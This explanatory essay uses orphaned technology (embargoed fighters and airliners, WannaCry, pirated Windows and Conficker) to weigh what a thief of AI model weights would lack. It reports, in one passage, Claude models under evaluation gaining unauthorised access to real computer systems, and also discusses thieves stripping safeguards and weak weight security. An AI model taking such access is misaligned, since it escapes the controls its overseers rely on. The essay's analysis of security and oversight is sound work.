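# Technology operated without its maker's support, and what it suggests about stolen AI models

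## What does a maker keep supplying after the sale, and what would a thief of an AI model lack?

Orphaned technology is technology that people keep using without its maker's support. The maker may refuse to help, usually because a government forbids it, or may have stopped helping anyone. In other cases, such as pirated software, the user was never entitled to help. Airlines, air forces, hospitals and ordinary computer owners have all been in this position, some for decades. Iran, for example, was still flying American-built F-14 fighters long after the United States cut off support in 1979.

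The most capable AI models are large files. A thief who copied one could run it on other computers, but would lack the fixes, records and staff of the company that trained it. It is unclear how much of a handicap that would be. No theft of a leading company's closed model has been publicly confirmed, so the nearest evidence comes from older machines and programs whose users lost the maker's support or never had it.

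### What the thief would hold

The files contain the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model answers well. A large model has billions of them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, singled them out in a report on AI security because they condense everything that is hard to get: computing power, training data and improvements in method. RAND cited a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model below half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, the GPT-4 training bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old, but the gap between the two costs remains. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, puts the marginal cost of reusing a stolen model at close to nothing.

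According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only its architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is compact enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might also work it out from the weights.

A thief would not get the developer's later versions of the model. Companies serve a model from a checkpoint, a saved set of weights, and according to *CloakLM* these checkpoints stay the same across millions of requests. When the developer wants different behaviour, it trains a new set of weights and swaps it in. A stolen copy gets no such updates. It will answer the same question as well in its fifth year as on its first day, but it will also keep every fault it had when it was stolen unless the thief trains the fault away. That is possible in principle, since anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune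 them, meaning train them further on a smaller set of examples.

Someone who copies a model's weights may also get some of its safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, locates many safeguards in the weights or in layers tightly coupled to them. Other safeguards run outside the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed several in its February 2026 risk report, including classifiers that screen conversations in real time, later monitoring of traffic, access controls, rewards for people who report flaws, and a rapid-response process. Two products can differ only in these outer safeguards. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical weights, and Fable 5 just has broader blocking classifiers. A thief who stole the weights of either model would therefore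 have the weights of both.

A thief who intended to misuse a model would see the missing classifiers as an advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such a person could also remove the safeguards inside the weights, and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a developer. Past cases of machines running without their maker's support add little about that danger, but they bear on whether a technology keeps working well for the person who holds it.

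### Support refused, never due, or ended

An embargoed operator usually bought the machine legally and had the maker's help for a while. When the maker's government ends that help, the operator still has manuals, trained crews and spare parts, but all of these run down from then on. Russian airlines with Western-built jets have been in this position since 2022.

A pirate or a thief starts with whatever came with the copy. Nobody trained them, and they can hardly report a fault to the maker. But the maker still supports its paying customers, and some of that support reaches outsiders as published fixes and public warnings.

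Support can also end for everybody. Software companies set an end of life for a product, the date after which they stop issuing routine fixes, and some makers go out of business. Users usually have notice and can legally organise among themselves, but the maker is no longer producing fixes they could use.

A stolen AI model is like a pirated copy. The developer would keep improving its own version, so the thief's would fall behind.

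### The five parts of maker's support

Spare parts, such as seals, pumps and turbine blades, are the most visible thing a maker keeps supplying, and each comes with papers that prove its origin. A model's weights do not wear out, so the only AI counterpart is the chips and serving software the model runs on, which a thief can look for elsewhere.

A maker also supplies corrections to a design after selling it. In aviation, these are redesigned components or new procedures. In software, they are patches that repair a fault or close a security hole. The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 spread through computers that lacked such a patch. For an AI model, a correction would be retrained weights or an updated classifier in front of the model.

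The maker also collects failure data from all its users, so it can spot a fault that any single user would meet too rarely to recognise. AI developers get similar data by monitoring traffic across many customers and taking reports from outside testers.

The role of design authority is harder to see from outside. A design authority is the organisation with the data and the legal responsibility to judge whether a design, repair or modification is safe. A mechanic can measure a dent in a wing, but deciding whether the wing can still carry its load requires the maker's original stress calculations and test results. The AI equivalent is the team with the training records and test results to judge whether a change that fixes one behaviour has made another worse.

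Finally, makers supply training and field technicians, who teach a customer's crews and sometimes live at the customer's base for years. AI developers offer documentation and engineers who help customers get a model working, though users of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also share some of that knowledge with each other.

### One fault, from first report to repair

These parts depend on each other, as following a single fault shows. In an invented but ordinary case, an airliner type has 600 aircraft in service, each making 1,500 flights a year, and a fitting in its landing gear cracks about once in 50,000 flights.

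A mechanic at one airline finds a crack in a fitting during a routine check, and the airline reports it to the maker. The world fleet makes 900,000 flights a year, and about 18 such cracks turn up in that time. Within months the maker's engineers can see which production batch is cracking, after how many landings, and how fast the cracks grow. They calculate how often airlines must inspect the fitting to catch a crack before the part breaks, and they design a stronger one. The maker then sends operators a service bulletin, a notice telling them how to inspect, repair or modify the aircraft.

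A bulletin is generally advice. If the aviation regulator judges the fault dangerous, it issues an airworthiness directive, which makes the inspection or repair compulsory by a deadline and often relies on the bulletin for the method. Airlines inspect, order the new fitting, install it and report what they found. If the cracks are growing faster than the engineers expected, the maker shortens the interval between inspections and the process repeats.

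Suppose an airline with 12 of these aircraft and 18,000 flights a year is cut off from the maker. It meets the crack on average once in nearly three years, so the first one looks like bad luck. The airline may still learn of the danger, because regulators publish their directives, but the bulletin with the detailed method normally goes to the maker's customers, and the new fitting comes through the maker's approved suppliers. If an inspector finds a crack somewhere the bulletin does not cover, nobody with the stress data will rule on whether the aircraft may fly. So the airline can know that it has a problem and still be unable to fix it properly. It can ground the aircraft, take a fitting from another one (cannibalisation), find or copy a part outside the approved chain, or keep flying despite the risk.

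A rough version of this cycle already exists in AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on July 30, 2026, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident from its own work. In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends). It added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permissible solution, and renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encouraged it.

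A thief with a copy from that June would have had the fault but none of the work on it, except what Anthropic published. The maker's help has limits, though. An aircraft maker usually knows how to repair a cracked fitting, whereas Anthropic called the science unsettled and wrote that finding the most worrying behaviours before release remains difficult.

### Availability, failure rate and severity

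Claims that a fleet "fell apart" or "kept flying" after losing its maker's support often rest on different measurements. Availability is the share of a fleet that its owner can use at a given time. Failure rate is failures divided by use, such as accidents per million flights or infections per thousand computers. Severity is how much harm a failure does. An engine that shuts down in cruise and one that tears itself apart have both failed, but the second failure is more severe.

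Suppose an air force owns 100 transport aircraft and loses the maker's support. Each usable aircraft makes 500 flights a year.

| | With support | Without support |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft owned | 100 | 100 |
| Usable on an average day | 80 | 40 |
| Availability | 80% | 40% |
| Flights a year | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Accidents in an average year | 2 | 1 |
| Accidents per million flights | 50 | 50 |

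Availability has halved but the accident rate per flight has not changed, as one would expect if the air force grounds every doubtful aircraft and strips it for parts to keep the others in good order. The number of accidents alone would suggest that safety had improved, even though someone counting available aircraft would call it a collapse.

A few years without an accident in a small fleet are weak evidence that its operator is coping, because small counts vary a lot by chance. If accidents happen independently and average one a year, about 37 per cent of years will have none and about 26 per cent will have two or more. Even if the true rate doubled, roughly one year in seven would still have none.

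### Theft of weights, as far as the public knows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND did count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

The public reports from 2026 describe weak defences and unauthorised use, not a confirmed theft. In April, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. They could access Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes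 of learning of it, and the contractors never reached the weights. A company can cancel an access key but has no similar control over a copy of the model running on someone else's machines.

RAND's report also set out five levels of security for weights. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, cited a December Financial Times report that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below Level 3, which may stop criminals but not a capable state. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives much the same estimate for frontier companies in general. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story, as Faisal (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The objection matters little here because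 Anthropic had conceded the main point in August. Its risk report said that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that standard.

If so, the thief most likely to succeed is a state, which would have its own engineers and data centres and so would cope without the maker better than most software pirates do. Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as developers close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

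It is debatable how much the lack of a confirmed case proves. Weights can run to terabytes, and RAND reasoned that this makes copying easier to detect. Anthropic, for example, limits how much data can leave its systems. But a theft leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice it. Companies that do notice are not always required to tell anyone, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) call for better information-sharing rules to close this gap in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. A state that had succeeded would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

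Press coverage sometimes confuses theft with distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of another. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory issued in September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that disguise where requests come from. They said Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

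These companies allegedly queried the models on a huge scale and against the terms of use, which does not require a copy of anyone's weights. The agencies recommend, among other defences, altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which could only work against someone who still depends on the developer's servers. A company that distils also trains its own weights, and it has the training records and the engineers who did the work. It can correct its model and issue the next version, so the model still has its maker's support.

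## What did the WannaCry outbreak show about software left unpatched?

For a software user, losing the maker's support mostly means losing patches. The best-known case of what can happen to unpatched computers is WannaCry, ransomware that spread across the world on May 12, 2017, encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched two months earlier, although early press coverage blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting three years before.

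### From the flaw to the emergency patch

The flaw was in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. An attacker could make a computer run their code by sending it a malformed message, without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017 for the versions it then supported. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published a cache of attack tools from the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency. According to BetaNews' *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight the WannaCrypt ransomware attacks*, the code that WannaCry used came from that cache.

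WannaCry was also a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without human help. An infected computer contacted other addresses, on its own network and across the internet, and sent the attack code to any that responded. Each newly infected computer then did the same. If every infected computer infected one more each hour, a single infection would become about 1,000 in ten hours and about a million in twenty, as long as enough vulnerable machines remained. The leaked code did not always work, so WannaCry tried each address up to five times, according to *WannaCry* (2017), an account of the outbreak by the security company Kryptos Logic.

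Recorded Future's *WannaCry ransomware analysis* describes infections that began in Spain early on May 12 and quickly reached Britain, Russia, Japan, Taiwan and the United States. Before doing anything else, WannaCry tried to contact a web domain with a long, meaningless name, and it shut down if the domain existed. Its creators probably added this check to keep researchers from studying the program in a test environment. That evening a Kryptos Logic researcher known as MalwareTech registered the domain as part of routine work on such programs, without realising at first that it was a kill switch. The worm could still get into unpatched computers, but it no longer encrypted anything as long as it could reach the domain. Some network operators may have put their users back at risk by mistakenly blocking the domain.

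Late the same day Microsoft published a patch for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003. Its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) called this step "highly unusual". Until then Microsoft had supplied fixes for these versions only through custom support, a paid programme for corporate customers. So Microsoft could still repair XP in 2017, but most XP users had no right to the repair.

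The usual estimate is that WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Kryptos Logic, which could see every contact with the kill-switch domain, thought that was too low. It estimated that WannaCry disrupted a few hundred thousand computers before the kill switch took effect and infected another 2 to 3 million afterwards without damaging them. The estimate of 2 to 3 million depends on guesses about how often people restart their computers and how many computers share one internet address.

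### Infections by version of Windows

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, counted the WannaCry attacks that its software detected and blocked. The table compares its figures, as reported in Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry* and Neowin's *New report indicates almost all WannaCry victims were on Windows 7*, with each version's share of all Windows PCs in the month before the outbreak.

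| Version | Share of Windows PCs | Share of Kaspersky's detections | Free patch in March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7 | 53% | 98.4% | Yes |
| Windows 10 | 29% | Almost none | Yes |
| Windows XP | 8% | About 0.1% | No |

Adjusted for how many computers ran each system, Windows 7 appeared in Kaspersky's tally roughly 150 times as often as XP. That ratio is crude, because Kaspersky's customers are not a random sample of computer owners and a blocked attack is not an infection. The Washington Times (2017) reported that BitSight, a firm that rates companies' security, looked at 160,000 computers infected by WannaCry and found that 67 per cent were running Windows 7 without the latest updates. Windows 7 was far ahead in both counts, though the gap between 67 and 98 per cent is large.

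Windows XP had the same flaw and no patch, yet it was nearly absent among infected machines. Kryptos Logic investigated by putting an infected server on a test network with several versions of Windows. The worm infected Windows 7 after multiple attempts. It failed to infect XP with either of the two service packs (bundles of updates) tested, though one of the two crashed at random. When the researchers manually installed the hidden entry point that the worm normally creates for itself, both XP machines kept crashing and restarting. WannaCry did encrypt an XP computer's files if someone ran the program directly on it.

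XP users therefore escaped because the attack code worked badly on XP. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, told Computerworld that the attackers had concentrated on the most widespread version of Windows. He suspected that Microsoft issued the XP patch because it feared someone would adapt the code for XP. The infection counts may also understate the harm to XP users. Kryptos Logic thought WannaCry had probably caused many unexplained crashes, which those counts would not include. A crash is less severe than losing every file, but a computer that keeps restarting is unusable.

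### The health service in England

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by the body that scrutinises British public spending, gives the fullest account of how WannaCry affected one large organisation. The worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, which run England's hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices. A larger group, the other 46, reported disruption without being infected, in many cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution or shared data with an infected trust.

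The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that about 19,500 appointments were lost and identified at least 139 cancelled urgent referrals for possible cancer. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients.

More than 90 per cent of the service's devices ran Windows 7, and most of the infected devices were running it without the March patch. NHS Digital, the service's national technology body, had sent alerts on March 17 and April 28 asking trusts to install it. Nobody had a formal way of checking whether they did. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack and failed all of them, but it had no power to make them act. Even without the patch, trusts could have protected themselves by managing the firewalls between their networks and the internet.

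About 5 per cent of the service's computers and medical equipment still ran XP. NHS Digital described XP devices as a minority of the problems it identified. There were so few XP devices that they would have been a minority of the infections even if each had been several times as likely to be infected as a Windows 7 machine.

Some of those XP systems were inside medical equipment such as MRI scanners, which hospitals could not update themselves. Microsoft had to supply the patch and the scanner's vendor had to install it, but NHS England and NHS Digital said that vendors' support was often poor. A hospital could keep the worm out by isolating a scanner from the network, but staff might then be unable to send images to doctors elsewhere in the hospital.

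Chance also affected which trusts were infected. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions that the worm reached early in the day, before the kill switch took effect. Infected trusts also tended to be large. Some trusts told the National Audit Office that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain, and the worm spread easily through big networks.

### No patch, an unused patch and an unlicensed copy

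WannaCry's possible victims stood in three different relations to Microsoft, and it is easy to draw the wrong lesson by running them together.

XP users outside custom support really had lost Microsoft's support. They had no patch to install until the evening of the attack, when the kill switch was already limiting the damage. They could use firewalls, isolation and other companies' antivirus software. These were real substitutes, since every attack in Kaspersky's count was one that its own product stopped. But the worm barely worked on XP, so the outbreak did not test how good the substitutes were, and it is poor evidence either way on whether XP users could manage without Microsoft.

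Windows 7 users had a free patch for 59 days before the attack. Those who installed it were safe from the worm, which is good evidence that Microsoft's patches were worth having. The others suffered much as they would have if the patch had never existed, but the cause was their own failure to install it rather than a lack of support from Microsoft. Their losses suggest that some of the harm seen among embargoed or pirate users might have happened even with full support, because a patch only helps an operator who has the staff and discipline to apply it.

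Less is known about people with unlicensed copies, though the kill switch protected them as well as paying customers. Kryptos Logic recorded very high counts in China and listed pirated Windows as one possible reason, along with slow adoption of Windows 10 and firewalls that left the file-sharing service open to the internet. It did not test any of these. People with pirated copies may be unable to get updates, may switch them off for fear of detection, or may neglect them as so many licensed users did. Telling these explanations apart would take data on both piracy and infection across many computers, and a count of one worm's victims is not enough.

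### Harmless for years, then everywhere at once

One of the XP versions that Kryptos Logic found vulnerable dates from 2004, so software with the flaw had been in use for well over a decade before WannaCry. Almost nobody outside the National Security Agency seems to have known how to exploit it, and an ordinary owner would have noticed nothing wrong. Unlike a crack in a landing gear, a software flaw does not grow with use. It does no damage until someone learns to exploit it, and then every unpatched copy is open to the same attack on the same day.

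The average failure rate does not show this difference. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 computers, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year.

- If the failures are independent, as with worn-out disks, about ten computers fail each year. The number rarely strays far from ten, and the organisation can plan for it.
- If all the computers share one flaw, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone attacks it, the average is still ten. But in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year all 1,000 fail.

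With the shared flaw, the organisation has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a failure, so a clean record would be almost no evidence of how much danger it faces. Real networks fall between the two cases because firewalls and differences between machines stop some attacks, but networks running unsupported software move closer to the shared-flaw case as known flaws accumulate.

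A patch can increase the risk to people who have not installed it, because a skilled attacker can compare the program before and after the update to work out which flaw the maker repaired. Users of an older, unsupported version with the same flaw face this risk too, but have no patch to install.

Some organisations still did not patch their computers after the worldwide alarm over WannaCry. Kryptos Logic, a security company, described one organisation with no sign of infection in the first 72 hours. A single infection appeared there on May 18, and a week later the organisation's network had contacted the kill-switch domain nearly 150,000 times, from which Kryptos Logic inferred that at least 15,000 computers were infected. The kill switch had prevented visible damage, so the owners may well have thought they were safe. Years later, Sophos, another security company, found variants of WannaCry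 still circulating among unpatched machines.

### Windows 10 since October 2025

Windows 10 is the largest current case of software at end of life. Microsoft ended regular free support for it on October 14, 2025. At the end of that month it ran on 41.71 per cent of Windows computers, according to StatCounter figures in Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 is falling behind*. A year later its share was 25.22 per cent, and Windows XP's was 0.04 per cent, according to WinFuture's *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026). TechRadar's *Has the death of Windows 10 finally begun?* notes that StatCounter measures website visits, so a heavily used computer counts for more than an idle one. Hale (2026), in *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs*, gave a lower figure of 16.9 per cent in July 2026. On either count, many people still use Windows 10, some because their hardware does not meet the requirements of Windows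 11.

Most of them can still get patches. Home users can enrol in extended security updates for free if they sync their settings with Microsoft, or for $30 or 1,000 of the company's reward points. The programme was due to end in October 2026, but Microsoft extended it to October 12, 2027 by editing a support page without an announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*. The extra free year does not apply to businesses, according to Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs for consumers*, and the cost of staying on Windows 10 rises each year.

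A home user who has not enrolled is therefore in much the same position as the Windows 7 users of 2017, because the maker has written the fix and will provide it on request. Unenrolled computers quickly fall behind on fixes. In September 2026 Microsoft issued a record 966 fixes, two of them for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and an unenrolled Windows 10 computer received none, as Bissett (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote*.

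It is not yet clear how many infections have followed, because nobody appears to have published counts for 2026 that separate enrolled from unenrolled Windows 10 computers. Hale reported that the average Windows 10 device had about three times as many known, active flaws as a Windows 11 device. This measures exposure, and XP's experience in 2017 is a reason not to assume that infections rise in proportion. An older study, BitSight's *A Growing Risk Ignored*, found that organisations with more than half their computers on outdated operating systems were almost three times as likely to suffer a publicly disclosed breach. Some of that difference probably reflects careless management, which would lead an organisation both to keep old systems and to neglect other defences.

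## Are pirated copies infected more often because they miss updates?

Countries where more people use pirated software also tend to have more malware (harmful programs), and missed updates are probably part of the reason. It is hard to say how much they contribute, because piracy and infection can be linked in three ways. The copy may already contain malware when the user gets it. The user may go without patches, as many licensed Windows 7 users did before WannaCry. Or people who pirate may be poorer or less careful than people who pay, and would catch more malware on any copy. Only the missed patches involve the maker's support, but most published figures measure malware in the copy or mix all three.

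### Malware that comes with the copy

To test directly for malware bundled with pirated software, researchers at the National University of Singapore sent buyers posing as ordinary customers to computer shops in 11 countries in late 2013 and early 2014. The buyers never asked for pirated software, but sellers often included it to close a sale. In *Malware in Pirated Software*, Kumar, Madhavan and colleagues scanned the disks of 194 of these new computers with five antivirus programs and found malware on 63 per cent. Nobody had used the computers yet, so the owners' habits cannot explain the result. The share ranged from 31 per cent in the United States to 100 per cent in Mexico, but these national figures are rough because each country's sample had 20 computers or fewer.

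In the university's later test, Iqbal, Aman and colleagues ran seven antivirus programs on about 750 pirated programs from new computers, DVDs and file-sharing networks. They published the results in 2024 in *Unveiling the Connection Between Malware and Pirated Software in Southeast Asian Countries*. The average detection rate was about 34 per cent for adware (programs that force advertisements on the user), about 35 per cent for Trojans (malware disguised as something useful) and about 3 per cent for viruses.

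The rates are detections per 100 programs, and one program can contain several pieces of malware, which is how the rate for the DVDs reached 117 per cent. The rate was 96 per cent for the new computers and 26 per cent for the downloads. Iqbal and colleagues treat the 96 per cent as the chance of getting malware with a new computer, but detections per program do not measure that chance. They also bought the DVDs and computers in 2015 and 2016 but collected the downloads in 2022, which may be why the downloads look cleaner.

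Antivirus programs also disagree about what counts as malware. The most sensitive of the seven reported 132 detections per 100 programs, and the least sensitive reported 30. Some flagged AutoKMS, a tool that activates Windows and Office without a licence. Iqbal and colleagues consider it harmless if it comes from a trusted source. Kumar and colleagues had counted 55 strains of such "hacktools", nearly as many as Trojans, and took them as a sign of organised crime. Some of those detections may just have been of the tools that made the piracy possible. Neither team tested licensed copies for comparison.

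Still, criminals do use pirated software to spread malware. Kammerstetter, Platzer and Wondracek (2012), in *Vanity, cracks and malware*, studied the trade in tools for defeating copy protection, including cracks, which disable a program's licence check, and key generators, which produce false licence keys. Both Singapore teams cite their work on bundling. Sites that offer these tools can earn money from infections. Trend Micro's *Websites Hosting Cracks Spread Malware, Adware* (2021) traced several kinds of malware on such sites to pay-per-install networks, which pay for each computer on which a given program is installed. One of the malware programs searched browsers for saved passwords.

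A user can avoid this risk without the maker's help by staying away from these sources. Someone who gets a clean copy of the maker's own files does not face it at all.

### Computers that kept getting reinfected

The clearest sign of harm from missed patches came in 2018, when the antivirus company Avira investigated why some customers' computers were repeatedly infected. Paganini (2018) reported in *Cracked Windows installations are serially infected with EternalBlue exploit code* that Avira found about 300,000 computers that still had the flaw WannaCry had used. Many were running activation cracks, and Avira concluded that their owners could not or would not install updates.

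To stop the infections, Avira disabled the old, flawed file-sharing protocol on about 14,000 computers a day. According to SecurityWeek, the company thought this was working. If so, the infections were coming over the network through the unpatched flaw, since malware hidden in the pirated copies would not have needed it. Disabling the protocol was another substitute for the maker's patch, though it removed an outdated feature.

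Avira did not publish the share of these computers that ran cracks, or how often licensed but unpatched computers were reinfected. It noted that piracy was common in most of the worst-affected countries. But Taiwan came second on its list, though only 38 per cent of software installed there was unlicensed in 2013.

Malware in a pirated copy can also cause a computer to miss its patches. *Crackonosh*, a report by the antivirus company Avast, describes malware that arrives with cracked programs and then disables both Windows Update and Microsoft's antivirus program. Avast counted more than 222,000 affected devices. If a worm later infects one of those computers through an old flaw, both the missing patch and the malware in the original copy are causes of the infection.

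### What the country correlations can show

The figures that software companies quote most often compare whole countries. *Unlicensed Software and Cybersecurity Threats* (Gantz, Soper and colleagues, 2015) compared the share of software that was unlicensed in 81 countries with the share of computers that encountered malware over three months. The correlation was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. BSA, a trade association of software makers, paid for the study, and most of the researchers worked for IDC, a market-research company. The encounter figures come from computers running Microsoft's security software and, like Kaspersky's WannaCry count, include malware that the software blocked.

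The study also presents a regression in which piracy accounts for 62 per cent of the variation between countries. Because piracy is the only predictor, that figure is the square of the correlation and adds no further evidence.

Gantz and colleagues controlled for nothing else, including income, education and the age of people's computers. Their own country table suggests that this matters:

| Unlicensed share of software | Countries | Correlation with malware encounters |
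|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | 47 | 0.74 |
| 60% or more | 34 | 0.18 |
| All | 81 | 0.79 |

Nearly all the rich countries are in the first group, and they have the least piracy and the fewest encounters. Among the high-piracy countries, the relationship between piracy and encounters almost disappears. Nigeria, where 81 per cent of software was unlicensed, had an encounter rate of 21 per cent, the same as South Africa, where 34 per cent was unlicensed. Turkey, where 60 per cent was unlicensed, had a rate of 43 per cent.

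A narrower range of piracy rates would weaken the correlation by itself, but the slope also falls. Across all 81 countries, a piracy rate ten percentage points higher goes with a malware encounter rate 3.7 points higher. Among the 34 high-piracy countries, the difference is about 1.4 points. This looks more like a difference between rich and poor countries than a steady effect of piracy, although inaccurate piracy estimates in some countries could also flatten the slope.

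IDC repeated the exercise with funding from Microsoft in *Causes and Costs of Security Threats from Pirated Software in Europe 2017* (2017), which covers 102 countries and gives a correlation of 0.77. IDC claims that this is stronger than the correlation between smoking and lung cancer, and that its research proves causation. Its evidence for causation is mostly tests that found malware in pirated software. Those tests are good evidence that bundling happens, but they don't show how much of the gap between countries comes from bundling, missed patches or poverty.

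### Was China an exception?

Critics raised China as a counterexample in 2009, after a Microsoft manager argued that people with pirated Windows caught more malware because they were wary of updates. According to Infopackets' *Malware Rates linked to Windows Piracy*, China had nearly four times the American piracy rate, yet Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool cleaned only 6.7 computers there for every 1,000 times it ran, compared with 8.2 in the United States and 8.7 worldwide. France, another of the manager's examples, was also below average at 7.9, and only Brazil, at 25.4, fitted the argument.

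This objection is weaker than it looks. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) mentions that Microsoft delivers the removal tool through automatic updates. A computer with updates switched off would usually not run the tool, so the 6.7 figure mostly describes Chinese computers that were getting updates and largely omits the pirated copies that were not.

China looks worse on other measures. Its encounter rate in 2013 was 25 per cent, nearly twice the American rate, though below the roughly 32 per cent predicted by the trend across the 81 countries. Kumar and colleagues found malware on 85 per cent of the computers they bought there. So China is a good reason not to predict a country's infections from its piracy rate alone, but it is not evidence that people using pirated copies were safe.

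### The Conficker worm

The study of the Conficker worm by Asghari and colleagues is the best available test of whether piracy affects infection rates when malware bundled with pirated copies plays a smaller role. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, so even a pirated copy that came without malware could be infected. Later versions also spread through USB drives and weak passwords.

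Computers infected with Conficker tried to contact a changing list of web domains every day for instructions. Defenders took over those domains and logged each computer that connected, which gave Asghari and colleagues nearly six years of data. They compared 62 countries using the average number of internet addresses seen per hour, because a count over longer periods would have included some computers many times. They divided this average by the number of broadband subscribers and then by the share of computers running Windows XP or Vista, the main versions that Conficker could infect.

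Finally, they fitted this equation to each country's peak:

log(peak infections) = a + b₁ × (ICT development) + b₂ × (piracy rate) + error

ICT development is an index of a country's computer and internet infrastructure, use and skills. The piracy rates came from BSA. High and low mean one standard deviation above and below the average. With ICT development held constant, high-piracy countries had peaks 5.5 times as high as low-piracy countries, and the reported margin of error puts the true ratio between about 3 and 9. With piracy held constant, countries with low ICT development had peaks 2.2 times as high as those with high development. Together the two factors explained 78 per cent of the variation.

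This is much better evidence than a bare correlation, and it is hard to attribute the whole effect to poverty. But an index of ICT development is an imperfect measure of income or carefulness. The study also compared countries, not individual pirates and paying customers, and it didn't measure who had installed the patch. Missed updates are the most natural explanation because the worm exploited a patched flaw, but pirates may also have had weaker passwords or no antivirus program.

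The study also has some evidence that habits and poverty matter. The 5.5 figure describes the peak of the outbreak, not how quickly people cleaned up afterwards. In the typical country the number of infected computers fell by 37 per cent a year. In many countries it fell more slowly than the use of XP and Vista, so infected users there were slower than average to replace their computers. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected.

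Cost may explain some of this. Kshetri and Voas (2019) report in *Trusting Pirated Software* that the home edition of Windows 10 cost about $111 in India in 2017, when the average monthly income was $162. Someone who cannot afford Windows may also be unable to afford a newer computer or help removing malware.

### Could pirates get the updates?

Microsoft's policy on updates for pirated copies has changed over time, and pirates have not always believed it. *The Countervailing Incentive of Restricted Patch Distribution* (Rahman, Kannan and Tawarmalani, 2006) described Windows Genuine Advantage, under which Microsoft checked that a copy was legitimate before letting the user download updates or patches. In June 2006, Microsoft sent a version of the checking program to XP users as a high-priority update. Within days it had wrongly identified thousands of computers as running counterfeit Windows,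 according to Infopackets, and a class-action lawsuit followed.

Asghari and colleagues noted that by 2015 Microsoft consistently said it would send security updates to unlicensed copies too. They added that pirates often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable their copy. That fear was understandable after 2006, since Microsoft had used its update system to look for pirates. IDC's 2017 report also lists fear of discovery among users' reasons for skipping updates, along with finding them too much trouble. In 2019, Kshetri and Voas still assumed that pirates had no access to patches.

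Pirates who switched off available updates were in much the same position as the licensed Windows 7 users who ignored the March 2017 patch. The Conficker study probably counted many such pirates, so its 5.5-fold difference does not cleanly measure the effect of a maker withholding support.

### Should a maker let pirates patch?

A software company might want to deny patches to pirates to make the pirated copy worse and give people a reason to pay. But this also endangers paying customers, because attackers have more to gain from finding flaws when many pirated copies are unpatched.

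Rahman and colleagues put this into equations. Suppose a user values the software at v. The benefit of buying it, and of pirating it, is then:

- Buyer: (1 − β(1 − x)) × v − p
- Pirate: (1 − β(1 − xz)) × v × (1 − α)

Here p is the price, β is the chance that an attacker finds a usable flaw, x is the share of attacks that the patch stops, and z is 1 if pirates can get the patch and 0 if they cannot. Government enforcement reduces the value of a pirated copy by the fraction α. Each user picks the better option, and the attacker works harder when more computers are exposed.

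The table shows a hypothetical case in which the patch stops three-quarters of attacks, enforcement reduces a pirated copy's value by a tenth, and the price is 8 per cent of the software's value to the user who values it most.

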